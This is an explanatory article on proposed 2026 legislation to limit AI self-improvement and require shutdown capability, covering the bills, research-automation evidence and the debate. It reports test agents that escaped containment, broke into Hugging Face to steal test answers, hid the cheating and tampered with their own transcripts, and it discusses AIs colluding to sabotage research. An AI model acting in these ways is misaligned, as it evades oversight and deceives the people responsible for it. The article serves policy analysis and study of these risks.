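# Legal limits on AI self-improvement and on AI that is hard to shut down

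## What the proposals would restrict, and how they reached legislatures

In the summer of 2026, lawmakers, mostly in the United States, began to write two kinds of limits on AI into bills. One would restrict systems that improve themselves or build their own successors, and the other would restrict systems that people could not stop in an emergency. Supporters of both fear that people could lose control of very capable AI, and some of them run or work for the companies that build it.

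### How a frontier model is made, copied and run

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. It is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. In pre-training, the developer's computers feed the model text, have it predict the next word and adjust the weights after each error. The predictions are random at first, but by the end the model predicts the next word of a randomly chosen document significantly better than people can, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*. The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on carefully chosen data, which steers it towards specialised tasks and the behaviour the developer wants.

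Compute, the computing power needed to train and run a model, is the expensive part of AI development. Training a frontier model requires so many specialised chips that only a few companies can afford it. Laws usually call these companies frontier developers, though each law sets its own threshold.

Copying a finished model is cheap by comparison. The weights are a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run one copy of the model or a thousand at once. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access can stop every copy by stopping the servers. It can no longer do so if it publishes the weights or someone steals them. Shutdown capability, the practical ability to stop every running copy that the responsible party controls, therefore depends a good deal on who has the weights.

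Early chatbots only returned text. Developers now also run models as agents, which can execute code, operate other software and delegate parts of a job to other agents. Much of this happens out of public view through internal deployment, in which developers use models inside the company before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that what outsiders know about how far AI has taken over AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures by the companies.

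### Three degrees of self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself or builds a more capable successor, which then does the same. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) distinguishes improving, self-improving and recursively self-improving systems. A program that finds a faster way to do its own calculations has improved itself once, and the process becomes recursive when the improved version makes the next improvement. Turchin also argued that non-recursive gains in hardware, learning and code could add up to a mild form of superintelligence, or AI that surpasses human ability in nearly all domains.

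The laboratories' current work falls between ordinary software work and that full loop. Three levels of automation differ in how much people still decide.

At the lowest degree, AI helps human researchers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how this developed at the company in its post *When AI builds itself* (4 June 2026). Between 2023 and 2025, staff asked chatbots for short pieces of code and pasted them in. Later, coding agents wrote and edited whole files. Claude now also checks proposed code changes for defects, while people choose what to build and how.

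At the middle degree, AI runs the research and people direct it. A person sets a problem and a measure of success, and the AI proposes hypotheses, tests them, reads the results and tries again. In April 2026 Anthropic published a study of this type, in which Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Human researchers chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

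At the highest degree of self-improvement, an AI would build its successor without people. It would decide what to try, then design and train the new model, which would do the same in turn. Anthropic calls this closing the loop. "We are not there yet", the company wrote in June, and it described the remaining human advantage as judgement about which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach has reached a dead end.

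Estimates of when that advantage might disappear are guesses by people close to the work. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent, as Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In December the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought that recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives this as a reason for endorsing a California bill of a kind he would not have endorsed a year earlier.

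"Recursive self-improvement" has more than one meaning. Anthropic uses the term only for the fully autonomous loop. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, a report for Fortune, used it for AI systems that take over meaningful parts of designing and training their successors, which Anthropic says is close to what already happens at the company. Depending on the definition, a ban could therefore forbid something that no company has announced or something that several already do daily.

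### Two limits that do not depend on each other

The limit on self-improvement would ban, cap or delay the use of AI to build more capable AI. The limit on hard-to-stop AI would require the people responsible for a system to be able to shut down every copy they control in an emergency, and would bar them from building or running a system they could not stop.

A system can have either property without the other. A closed loop of AI researchers running in a single building, on machines whose power a technician can cut, would improve itself but could still be shut down. Researchers at the University of Toronto built a computer worm in a laboratory from an openly available AI tool, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* reports that the worm changes its way of attacking as it spreads from one device to the next. Outside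 the laboratory, a worm like that could be very hard to stamp out even if it never built a better model.

An AI system can both improve itself and be hard to shut down. The worst fears are about a model that, while improving itself, alters the controls people could use to stop it. Some bills address both properties for this reason.

### From an idea to a bill

Older writing hardly separated them. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and soon far surpass human intelligence, which he called an "intelligence explosion". *RSI Is the New AGI*, a short history of the term "recursive self-improvement", traces the idea from Good to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who developed it in the 2000s and 2010s.

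Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon, which grows exponentially if each splitting atom sets off, on average, more than one further split, and dies out if it sets off fewer. Whether self-improvement took off would likewise depend on whether each gain in ability led to more than one further gain of the same size. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined how fast such a takeoff could be. In Turchin's summary, both writers held that past a certain threshold a self-improving AI would develop so fast that its makers could no longer change its goals.

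Turchin thought the comparison with a bomb was too simple. Intelligence is a measure of performance, not a physical thing that multiplies as neutrons do, and every new version of an AI needs testing to show that it is better. Confirming that a chess program has become one per cent stronger takes more than 10,000 games.

For decades this remained a matter for philosophers and a few specialists. The public campaign that followed first targeted the end product, superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published a call to prohibit its development until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates. The call did not mention AI research by AI, which became a political issue because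 of the companies' own account of their work.

### Summer 2026

In a June post, Anthropic published internal measurements of how much of its development work Claude now did, and concluded from them that the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. The company expected to slow or pause its own work if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It saw little use in one company stopping alone, since that would only change who was in the lead. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported that the company planned to raise the subject with lawmakers in the coming months.

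Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw "some marketing" in the post along with a lot of sincere belief, and The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both racing to sell shares to the public. A day before the post, OpenAI had published a different view, that democratic governments should set the rules rather than any company acting alone.

On 21 July legislators gained an incident they could cite, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the cybersecurity skills of two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger one for internal use only. According to Nolan, the models escaped a closed test environment, reached the open internet and entered Hugging Face's working systems to steal the answers to the test. Axios' *Bernie Sanders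 floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) put the number of agents, or running copies of the models, at over a thousand. It reported that they tried to hide the cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their instructions.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the break-in at Hugging Face a "significant security incident", as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. The known facts don't show that the model had plans of its own, as "rogue" suggests. OpenAI said the models were extremely focused on solving the test, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The models were not improving themselves. Shutdown did not fail either, since Hugging Face contained the intrusion and OpenAI afterwards deactivated the internal model and encrypted it. But OpenAI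 failed to contain the models during testing and to notice the break-in promptly. Hugging Face had detected it and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing.

The incident is thus direct evidence that agents can temporarily escape a developer's control, but at most indirect evidence about self-improvement. Sponsors of both limits have cited it anyway. Two days after the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill on shutdown. Lieu's office gave two reasons for the bill in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). One was the breach, and the other was a legal gap that had forced the Commerce Department to rely on an export law to halt two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities.

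More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a brief statement published on 28 July. They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They added that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

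The statement did not call for a pause or ask any company to slow down immediately. It carried weight because of who signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; and the chief scientist of Meta's AI work, Shengjia Zhao. Their agreement was limited. In comments collected by The Decoder, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI said he did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become too broad. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the laboratories to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

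According to Axios in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories might all be safer if they all slowed down, but any that did so alone would give a rival the lead. A law that binds every developer is one way to solve this problem, and legislators soon proposed several. In August, Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan introduced a bill to monitor AI self-improvement. In *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Whitesides's office presented the bill as a direct response to the signatories' statement.

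Senator Bernie Sanders went much further, with a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. The trade publication MeriTalk dates its introduction to 3 September, when its full text was not yet public, while Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that lawmakers unveiled it on 23 September. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that a bill in the United Kingdom sought a similar ban. In late September, Representative Ro Khanna shared the summary of a bill that would combine a ban on self-improving models with rules on shutdown. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act*, lists the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky had worked out the theory, among the groups Khanna had consulted.

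In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI urged the laboratories to agree among themselves on a common pace. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the summer's events. Bonta said OpenAI had since acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models gained access to outside networks, according to the San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

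On 7 December, the first day of the new session in Sacramento, Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker presented a bill to limit the compute used for self-improvement. Encode, which had helped to organise "Pacing the Frontier", is one of its sponsors. State Senator Jerry McNerney proposed a temporary pause, as The San Francisco Focal reported in *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026).

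Serious work on the California bills starts on 4 January 2027. Congress could cut that work short. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft, not yet introduced, that would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

| Date | Bill | Sponsor | Type of limit | Latest reported status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
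| 23 July 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Reps. Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R) | Shutdown | Introduced | Office of Rep. Ted Lieu |
| August 2026 | Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act (US) | Reps. George Whitesides (D) and Pat Harrigan (R) | Monitoring of self-improvement only | Introduced | Office of Rep. George Whitesides |
| 3 September 2026 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Sen. Bernie Sanders (I) and Rep. Greg Casar (D) | Permanent ban on superintelligence; pause on advanced AI development | Introduced | MeriTalk |
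| 28 September 2026 | Human Control Over AI Act (US) | Rep. Ro Khanna (D) | Temporary ban on self-improvement; shutdown | Planned; summary shared with the press | Stan |
| 7 December 2026 | SB 27, Keeping Human Control of AI Act (California) | State Sen. Josh Becker (D) | Compute cap and waiting period for self-improvement | Introduced | The San Francisco Focal |
| 7 December 2026 | SB 11 (California) | State Sen. Jerry McNerney (D) | Temporary moratorium on self-improvement | Introduced | Mowshowitz; The San Francisco Focal |

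## The case for and against limiting self-improvement

The argument for limiting self-improvement is a chain, and most critics attack a single link. The premises are:

1. AI can do most AI research, or soon will.
2. Each gain in AI ability makes the next one come sooner.
3. Capability then outruns testing and oversight.
4. The harm could be irreversible.
5. Companies in a race will not stop alone.

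Someone who accepts all five has a reason to want a law passed early, because the acceleration might be over before a legislature could respond. People who doubt that gains compound may still want rules for frontier models, but they have much less reason to single out self-improvement.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defends most of the chain. Its authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but also Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose employers would have to obey any limit. They want governments to collect data on automated AI research now and to prepare ways of pacing it, but they do not ask for a ban.

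### How much of the research AI already does

Much of the evidence for this trend comes from Anthropic. Chan and colleagues report that the company's AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of its approved code in January 2025 and over 80 per cent in May 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that each Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

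Lines of code are a poor measure of research progress. One reason, according to the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), is that AI-written code tends to be sloppier and less reliable than human code, and often nobody quite understands how it fits into the larger system. The post adds that these flaws matter less in AI research than elsewhere, because researchers mostly run experiments in small, self-contained projects.

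Another Anthropic figure bears more directly on the premise. The company estimates how much of its research and development Claude completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so a bias in how Claude rates its own work would distort the result.

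Anthropic has also compared Claude with its researchers on decisions about how to proceed in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude models from 2025 beat the researchers half the time, and that Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. This is direct evidence about judgement, the one advantage Anthropic still claimed for people in June.

Outside measurements show a similar trend but more weaknesses. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That length doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Extrapolating the faster trend, Chan and colleagues tentatively project that by mid-2028 models could complete research projects that would take a skilled person several months. They also note that GPT-6 fails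 some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

Cunningham and colleagues list other weaknesses. AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and they cannot complete some tasks without human help. Systems that score well on benchmarks do not always make people more productive in practice. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Trehan and Chopra, which found AI systems weak both at judging which research ideas are worth pursuing and at carrying them out. However, one automated system produced research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, although workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference.

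*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model in which research tasks are complementary, so plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. If a laboratory had a million AI programmers but still needed a person to choose the experiments, the programmers would soon be waiting for that person's decisions.

In the model, efficiency gains let the same chips do more AI research, while capability gains shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. On these assumptions, a developer that gained only in efficiency would eventually be limited by how fast people could do those tasks. Chan and colleagues think fast enough automation could overcome this limit, but they concede that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard.

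AI does not yet do most AI research in the full sense, even at the company with the most striking figures. But the trend is steep enough that lawmakers can reasonably plan for a time when it does.

### Whether each gain speeds the next

If the human bottleneck did disappear, the research workforce would grow to the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, Chan and colleagues estimate. They base this on OpenAI's capacity to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models produce) a day. Models use about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a researcher a day. They allow for an error of a factor of ten either way, and they assume that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

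Whether such a workforce would set off an accelerating process depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Economists describe this with r, the returns to research effort, which here is the number of times AI software's efficiency doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. If r is 2, for example, doubling the research quadruples the efficiency.

In the simplest version of the model, doubling efficiency requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But AI systems now do the research, and doubling the efficiency of their software makes them work twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

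| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the fifth doubling, if the first takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | about 1.35 times (slowing) | about 39 months |
| 1 | the same | 12 months |
| 1.2 | about 0.89 times (accelerating) | about 7.6 months |

The threshold at 1 is the one Yudkowsky described with his chain reaction. Below it AI still improves AI, but each round takes longer.

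Most of the debate about r relies on a few estimates from poor data. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r in three fields by comparing the number of published papers, a stand-in for research effort, with the pace of software progress. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 per cent interval lies wholly above 1 only for language models (1.07 to 3.21). In computer vision and in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error, the intervals reach well below 1, in one case to 0.38.

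Chan and colleagues averaged these estimates and calculated how fast progress would be after full automation if nothing else slowed it. Each doubling would take about 76 per cent as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would reach ten times today's pace after about a year and a half, so what now takes a year would take five weeks.

The simple formula would give a gentler 82 per cent for the same r. The results differ because the averaged estimates also imply that twice as many researchers make more than twice as much progress. That is hard to reconcile with a friction the paper lists, that researchers duplicate one another's work.

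Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their numbers support only limited conclusions. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision. Correcting for such borrowing might raise r. But their estimate of r might also be too high, because researchers found their software gains while compute was growing very fast, and some of those gains appear only in large training runs.

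The economic model behind r describes whole economies that grow by a few per cent a year. At extremes it absurdly implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress instantly, even though real researchers have to wait for experiments to finish.

Critics have raised similar doubts for other reasons. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites François Chollet, who argues that diminishing returns or more basic constraints would prevent a rapid escape from human control. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies, including one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), that found the same pattern in AI software as long as AI itself does not contribute to the research. The dispute is about how much AI's contribution would change that pattern.

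### Compute as a brake

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. A software feedback loop could multiply the number of researchers without providing more chips for their experiments.

To see what difference this makes, Ho and Whitfill made a separate estimate from OpenAI's growth after 2022. Each year, the company's compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training software roughly tripled. Weighting compute at two-thirds of research input and staff at one-third gives an r of just under 1. If compute then stops growing and only the number of AI researchers rises, only the one-third weight on staff counts, so all their estimates of r shrink by a factor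 of three and fall below the threshold.

That calculation assumes that extra labour can partly make up for missing compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to test this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* In their baseline model, researchers and compute substitute easily, so self-improvement could accelerate without more chips. In their other model, where experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, they find almost no substitution, so extra researchers achieve little without extra compute. Both models use limited data.

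The choice between them depends on whether small experiments show what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small runs and might learn to do it better. But Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and others, who found faster algorithmic progress at the frontier (2.5-fold a year) than at small scale (1.5-fold). If the best new methods help only in huge training runs, a fixed stock of chips will limit everyone's progress, however many AI researchers they have.

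Training also takes time, currently three months or more for the largest models, and the supply of internet text may not support even the present pace after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly overcome the shortage of text by having models generate their own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. In biology, though, checking an attempt often requires a slow laboratory experiment.

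Cunningham and colleagues avoided some of these problems by asking what companies would observe if the loop were already sustaining itself. For that to happen, the product of three quantities has to exceed 1: how much algorithms improve with research effort, how much model capability rises with better algorithms, and how much research effort rises with capability. They estimate the first at about 1 and the second at about 6.5, measuring capability on an index published by the research group Epoch AI. The third then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

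The available figure falls short of that. In a company survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. The company's models gained about 16 points over the same period, which works out to a productivity gain of about 9 per cent per point. The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the shortfall larger. They also think the effect of each point is growing, so an average over more than a year may understate the current effect.

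Researchers also disagree about how much a productivity gain speeds up AI progress. Anthropic estimated that it would need roughly ten times the gain it had observed to double the overall pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this far too cautious and guesses that about a fivefold acceleration of labour would be enough. If so, a true fourfold gain would already have brought a doubling close, so either the gain was smaller than the engineers thought or progress is about to speed up considerably.

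The evidence so far neither shows a self-sustaining acceleration nor rules one out within a few years. A limit might be worth having even if r turned out to be below 1, because replacing thousands of human researchers with the equivalent of millions would still cause a burst of progress, though it might later fade. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" as AI improves some parts of model training and is then held back by the parts it has not improved.

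### Whether testing and oversight could keep up

The worry about self-improvement is that AI may advance faster than people can keep up, since faster research does not by itself make AI dangerous. Ord (2026) writes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that self-improvement may advance capabilities faster than technical safety research, deliberation inside the company, and society's ability to understand and respond. A developer that releases a model once a year has months to study how it behaves, but a developer whose models improve every few weeks would have to test each one in days or use it before testing was complete.

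People would also see less of how AI is developed. Chan and colleagues argue that as humans do less AI research, they have fewer chances to notice faults and eventually lose the expertise to recognise them. A model with unwanted goals could then pass those goals on by tampering with its successor's training. Other AI systems could oversee the work instead, but nobody yet knows how to make such oversight reliable, and recent models have become harder to oversee.

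The break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence for this. OpenAI had meant its roughly 1,200 agents to work in isolation from one another, but they coordinated over a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with their own transcripts, which are among the records an overseer would read. These agents were not designing successors, but a developer that automates its research would depend on the same kinds of isolation and records.

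One reply is that AI would also speed up defence. This is plausible in cybersecurity, where defenders can find and repair flaws with the same tools that attackers use. Chan and colleagues doubt that it holds in biology. AI could help design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to patients one at a time.

Another reply is that the acceleration may be narrow. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tested whether progress had sped up on four measures. It had on three, all weighted towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that gives models five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. However, it had only about a year of earlier data, so the test might have missed one. Cunningham and colleagues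 also think that AI could improve quickly at developing better algorithms while its broader abilities and economic effects lag behind.

A narrow acceleration would give society more time to adapt to AI in fields such as medicine and law. But it could concentrate on the abilities that matter for escaping supervision. Automated AI research uses programming more than any other skill, and the agents also used programming to break into Hugging Face.

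### Irreversible harm

The case for acting before the evidence is complete depends on the possibility of irreversible harm. Chan and colleagues describe AI systems that keep operating outside their developer's machines and form lasting networks that people struggle to contain. The most extreme outcome they include is human extinction.

Self-improving AI could also let one group of people overpower the rest. Courts, rival companies and foreign governments can restrain a powerful actor only while it can't vastly outthink them, and a state with a modest military lead could use an intelligence explosion to make that lead decisive. A rival that feared this might strike first. If one group did gain a decisive lead, those it defeated might have no way to reverse the result.

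The same authors give reasons to doubt the worst outcomes. AI could become superhuman at mathematics or hacking years before it is superhuman in general. Even a generally superhuman system would have to wait for experiments, specialised materials and regulators. New capabilities might also spread quickly enough to keep any one actor from dominating.

Supporters of a limit can answer that wrongly imposing one is the lesser mistake, because a legislature can lift an unnecessary moratorium but cannot recall a system that has escaped. This argument has some force, but it assumes that delay is harmless and that officials will give the power back. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly written mechanism could let a government slow every company except one it favours. That company's advantage might also last.

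### Whether companies would stop alone

Anthropic and the employees who signed the July statement have largely conceded this premise. The concession is also convenient for the companies, because they can say they would slow down if everyone else did and carry on in the meantime.

How to stop an AI race depends on the developers' incentives. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, so only an outside penalty can stop them. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, suggests that AI development may be closer to a stag hunt, a game in which everyone prefers to hold back if the others do, but nobody wants to be the only one holding back. In that case, developers need assurance that the others will hold back more than they need the threat of punishment. Anthropic's conditional offer of June fits this description. A law could provide that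 assurance, at least among the companies it reached.

Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such opposition might slow the AI race even without legal limits, but it would restrain a feedback loop in software only if compute were the bottleneck, because the loop would run on chips that companies already own. If compute were the bottleneck, the acceleration would be a smaller worry to begin with.

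### Would an AI build a stronger successor?

Older accounts of the danger add a step in which the AI itself chooses to improve. The argument is that more ability makes almost any goal easier to reach, so a capable system would seek more ability whatever its goal was. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and the economist Joshua Gans have each argued against this that if people should fear an AI more capable than themselves, an AI should too.

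*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) starts from Nick Bostrom's story of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which seizes everything on Earth to make them. Gans models an economy in which the strong take from the weak. The paperclip AI begins with no power of its own. It could switch on a second AI that specialises in gaining power, but the second AI would use all resources, including the paperclip AI's, to gain more power. The paperclip AI would then make no paperclips, so it leaves the second AI switched off.

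The result depends on Gans's explicit assumptions that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specific goals, and that gaining power takes an AI that specialises in it. Gans accepts that the danger returns if a single AI can learn to gain power while keeping its original goal. It also returns if an AI is better than people at writing goals that its offspring will keep to.

Even if Gans's assumptions hold, his paperclip AI still switches on research AIs, because they do not seize resources and it can keep control of them. The proposed laws would restrict just this kind of AI, one that builds better AI researchers. Gans's argument is about AIs grabbing power, so it offers little reassurance about automated research.

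Salib finds Gans's assumptions too contestable and tries to do without them. He imagines an AI deciding whether to build a better version of itself. It cannot be sure that the new version will share its goals. Copying the formula that people used to train it would not guarantee that it does, because systems often learn something slightly different from what the formula rewards.

In an experiment that Salib describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce during training, and the AI learned to collect all of them. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it did not need. A successor could learn the wrong goal in the same way, and its maker could not easily check, because a model's learned goals are spread across billions of numbers that nobody can yet interpret.

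The outcome then depends on the order in which AIs gain three abilities: seeing the risk, improving AI, and making a stronger AI share their goals. An AI that could improve itself before it saw the risk would do so for a while. One that could pass on its goals would have nothing to fear and would improve itself without limit. Salib argues that AIs will tend to gain abilities in order of difficulty, and that seeing the risk is the easiest of the three. Most people can understand the risk, few can advance AI research, and nobody knows how to make a stronger AI share their goals. He therefore expects AI progress to level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

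He also thinks such AIs could keep to this as a group, because there might be only a few of them and they might be able to inspect one another's code. They might even sabotage human research by planting bugs or spoiling data.

Salib assumes an agent that knows its own goals, wants to keep them and can influence what happens next. A company can automate its research without such an agent, because its staff set the problem and the models work on it. Salib excludes from his argument AI tools that have no awareness of goals, and he says attempts to use them to improve AI deserve close scrutiny. Anthropic's figures show no sign of reluctance either, as Claude's share of the research rose steeply through August 2026.

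If a model refused to help build its successor, or secretly sabotaged the work, its developer would have lost control of it in another way. Salib still sees a role for regulation, but he wants it to concentrate on dangers he considers more likely, such as cyberattacks, deception and biological weapons.

### What a limit would cost

The acceleration that alarms supporters of a limit could also bring great benefits. Chan and colleagues write that an intelligence explosion might produce medical cures and new technologies years or decades sooner. If a limit delayed cures unnecessarily, the resulting deaths would also be an irreversible harm.

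The benefits lost by limiting self-improvement depend, like the danger, on the uncertain premise that gains in AI compound. If they do not, a limit forgoes only a modest speed-up. Even if they do, the benefits might arrive more slowly than the software, because new drugs need laboratory work and trials. Under a narrowly written limit, hospitals and laboratories could also keep using existing models, and would lose only the better models that automated research would have produced.

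The loss of safety research is harder to avoid. Anthropic's April 2026 study of how to supervise stronger models used Claude agents to do the research, so a broad ban on automated AI research would have stopped it. The agents found better solutions than human experts had, at least on a small scale. If AI can do such work on a large scale, a ban might prolong the time when nobody knows how to control advanced systems.

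A ban on self-improvement could exempt safety research, but the exemption would be difficult to police. Salib observes that anyone looking for ways to build AI that is both capable and safe will probably also find many ways to make it more capable without making it safe. A developer could therefore honestly call a project safety research and still end up with a more capable model. Chan and colleagues suggest encouraging the research that society wants through prizes, tax incentives and grants of compute. This would help safety research grow but would not settle what a ban should permit.

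The most politically influential objection is that rivals would ignore the limit. American companies have long said that if they stop, competitors in China will continue, with dire consequences for Americans. Salib thinks they have a point. International law has no dependable way to enforce commitments to pause, and in 2024 he expected that China would probably break such a commitment even if it made one.

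The faster one expects self-improvement to be, the more urgent a limit seems, but the more reckless it also seems for one country to stop alone. At today's pace, a country that stopped for six months would fall six months behind. If its rival had reached the tenfold pace in Chan and colleagues' calculation, the country would fall behind by five years of progress at today's rate.

Supporters of limits reply that a rival that set off an intelligence explosion would have the same trouble controlling it, and that an escaped system could spread across borders, so being first might bring no benefit. They add that if compute turns out to be the bottleneck, a rival with fewer chips could not gain a large lead quickly, and that if rivals learn much from the leader's models, slowing the leader would slow them too. These arguments do not guarantee that a country that stopped alone would be safe, and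 a treaty would answer the objection only if each side could verify the other's compliance.

The length and type of the limit also matter. The danger of falling behind China is a weak argument against making companies report how much of their research is done by AI, because reporting would hardly slow them down. It is a much stronger argument against a ban of several years that applied only to American companies.

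## How a law can define self-improvement

A ban on AI self-improvement needs a precise definition, though a law that only requires companies to report it can work with a vague one. If a ban covered every use of AI in building AI, it would stop ordinary software work at companies like Anthropic, where AI already writes most of the code. If it covered only AI that works without human approval, a company could comply by telling an engineer to approve everything without reading it.

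Ordinary usage doesn't help in choosing a definition, because it varies. The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as AI models building future AI models, while another Focal article from the same day describes it as AI improving itself without human intervention. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) uses the term for models that keep learning after their training ends. Under that usage, a customer-service assistant that learned from its mistakes would count, although it would never build another model.

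Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), a handbook for people who write and apply laws, assumes that no single definition of AI is correct. It treats each definition as a choice that affects how much a law covers, how officials enforce it and which institutions gain authority. The same is true of self-improvement, which current bills define in quite different ways.

### What the bills would cover

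Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that recursively self-improve. According to Stan's account of the summary, it would also ban models that change "their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls on their own". This second ban would apply even if the changes didn't make the model more capable.

"Objectives" is the hardest word in the definition to apply. A model has no list of objectives that an inspector could compare before and after a change, and any further training can shift how it behaves. The words "on their own" would exclude a model that changed a shutdown control at an employee's request. The summary covers the employee separately, through criminal penalties.

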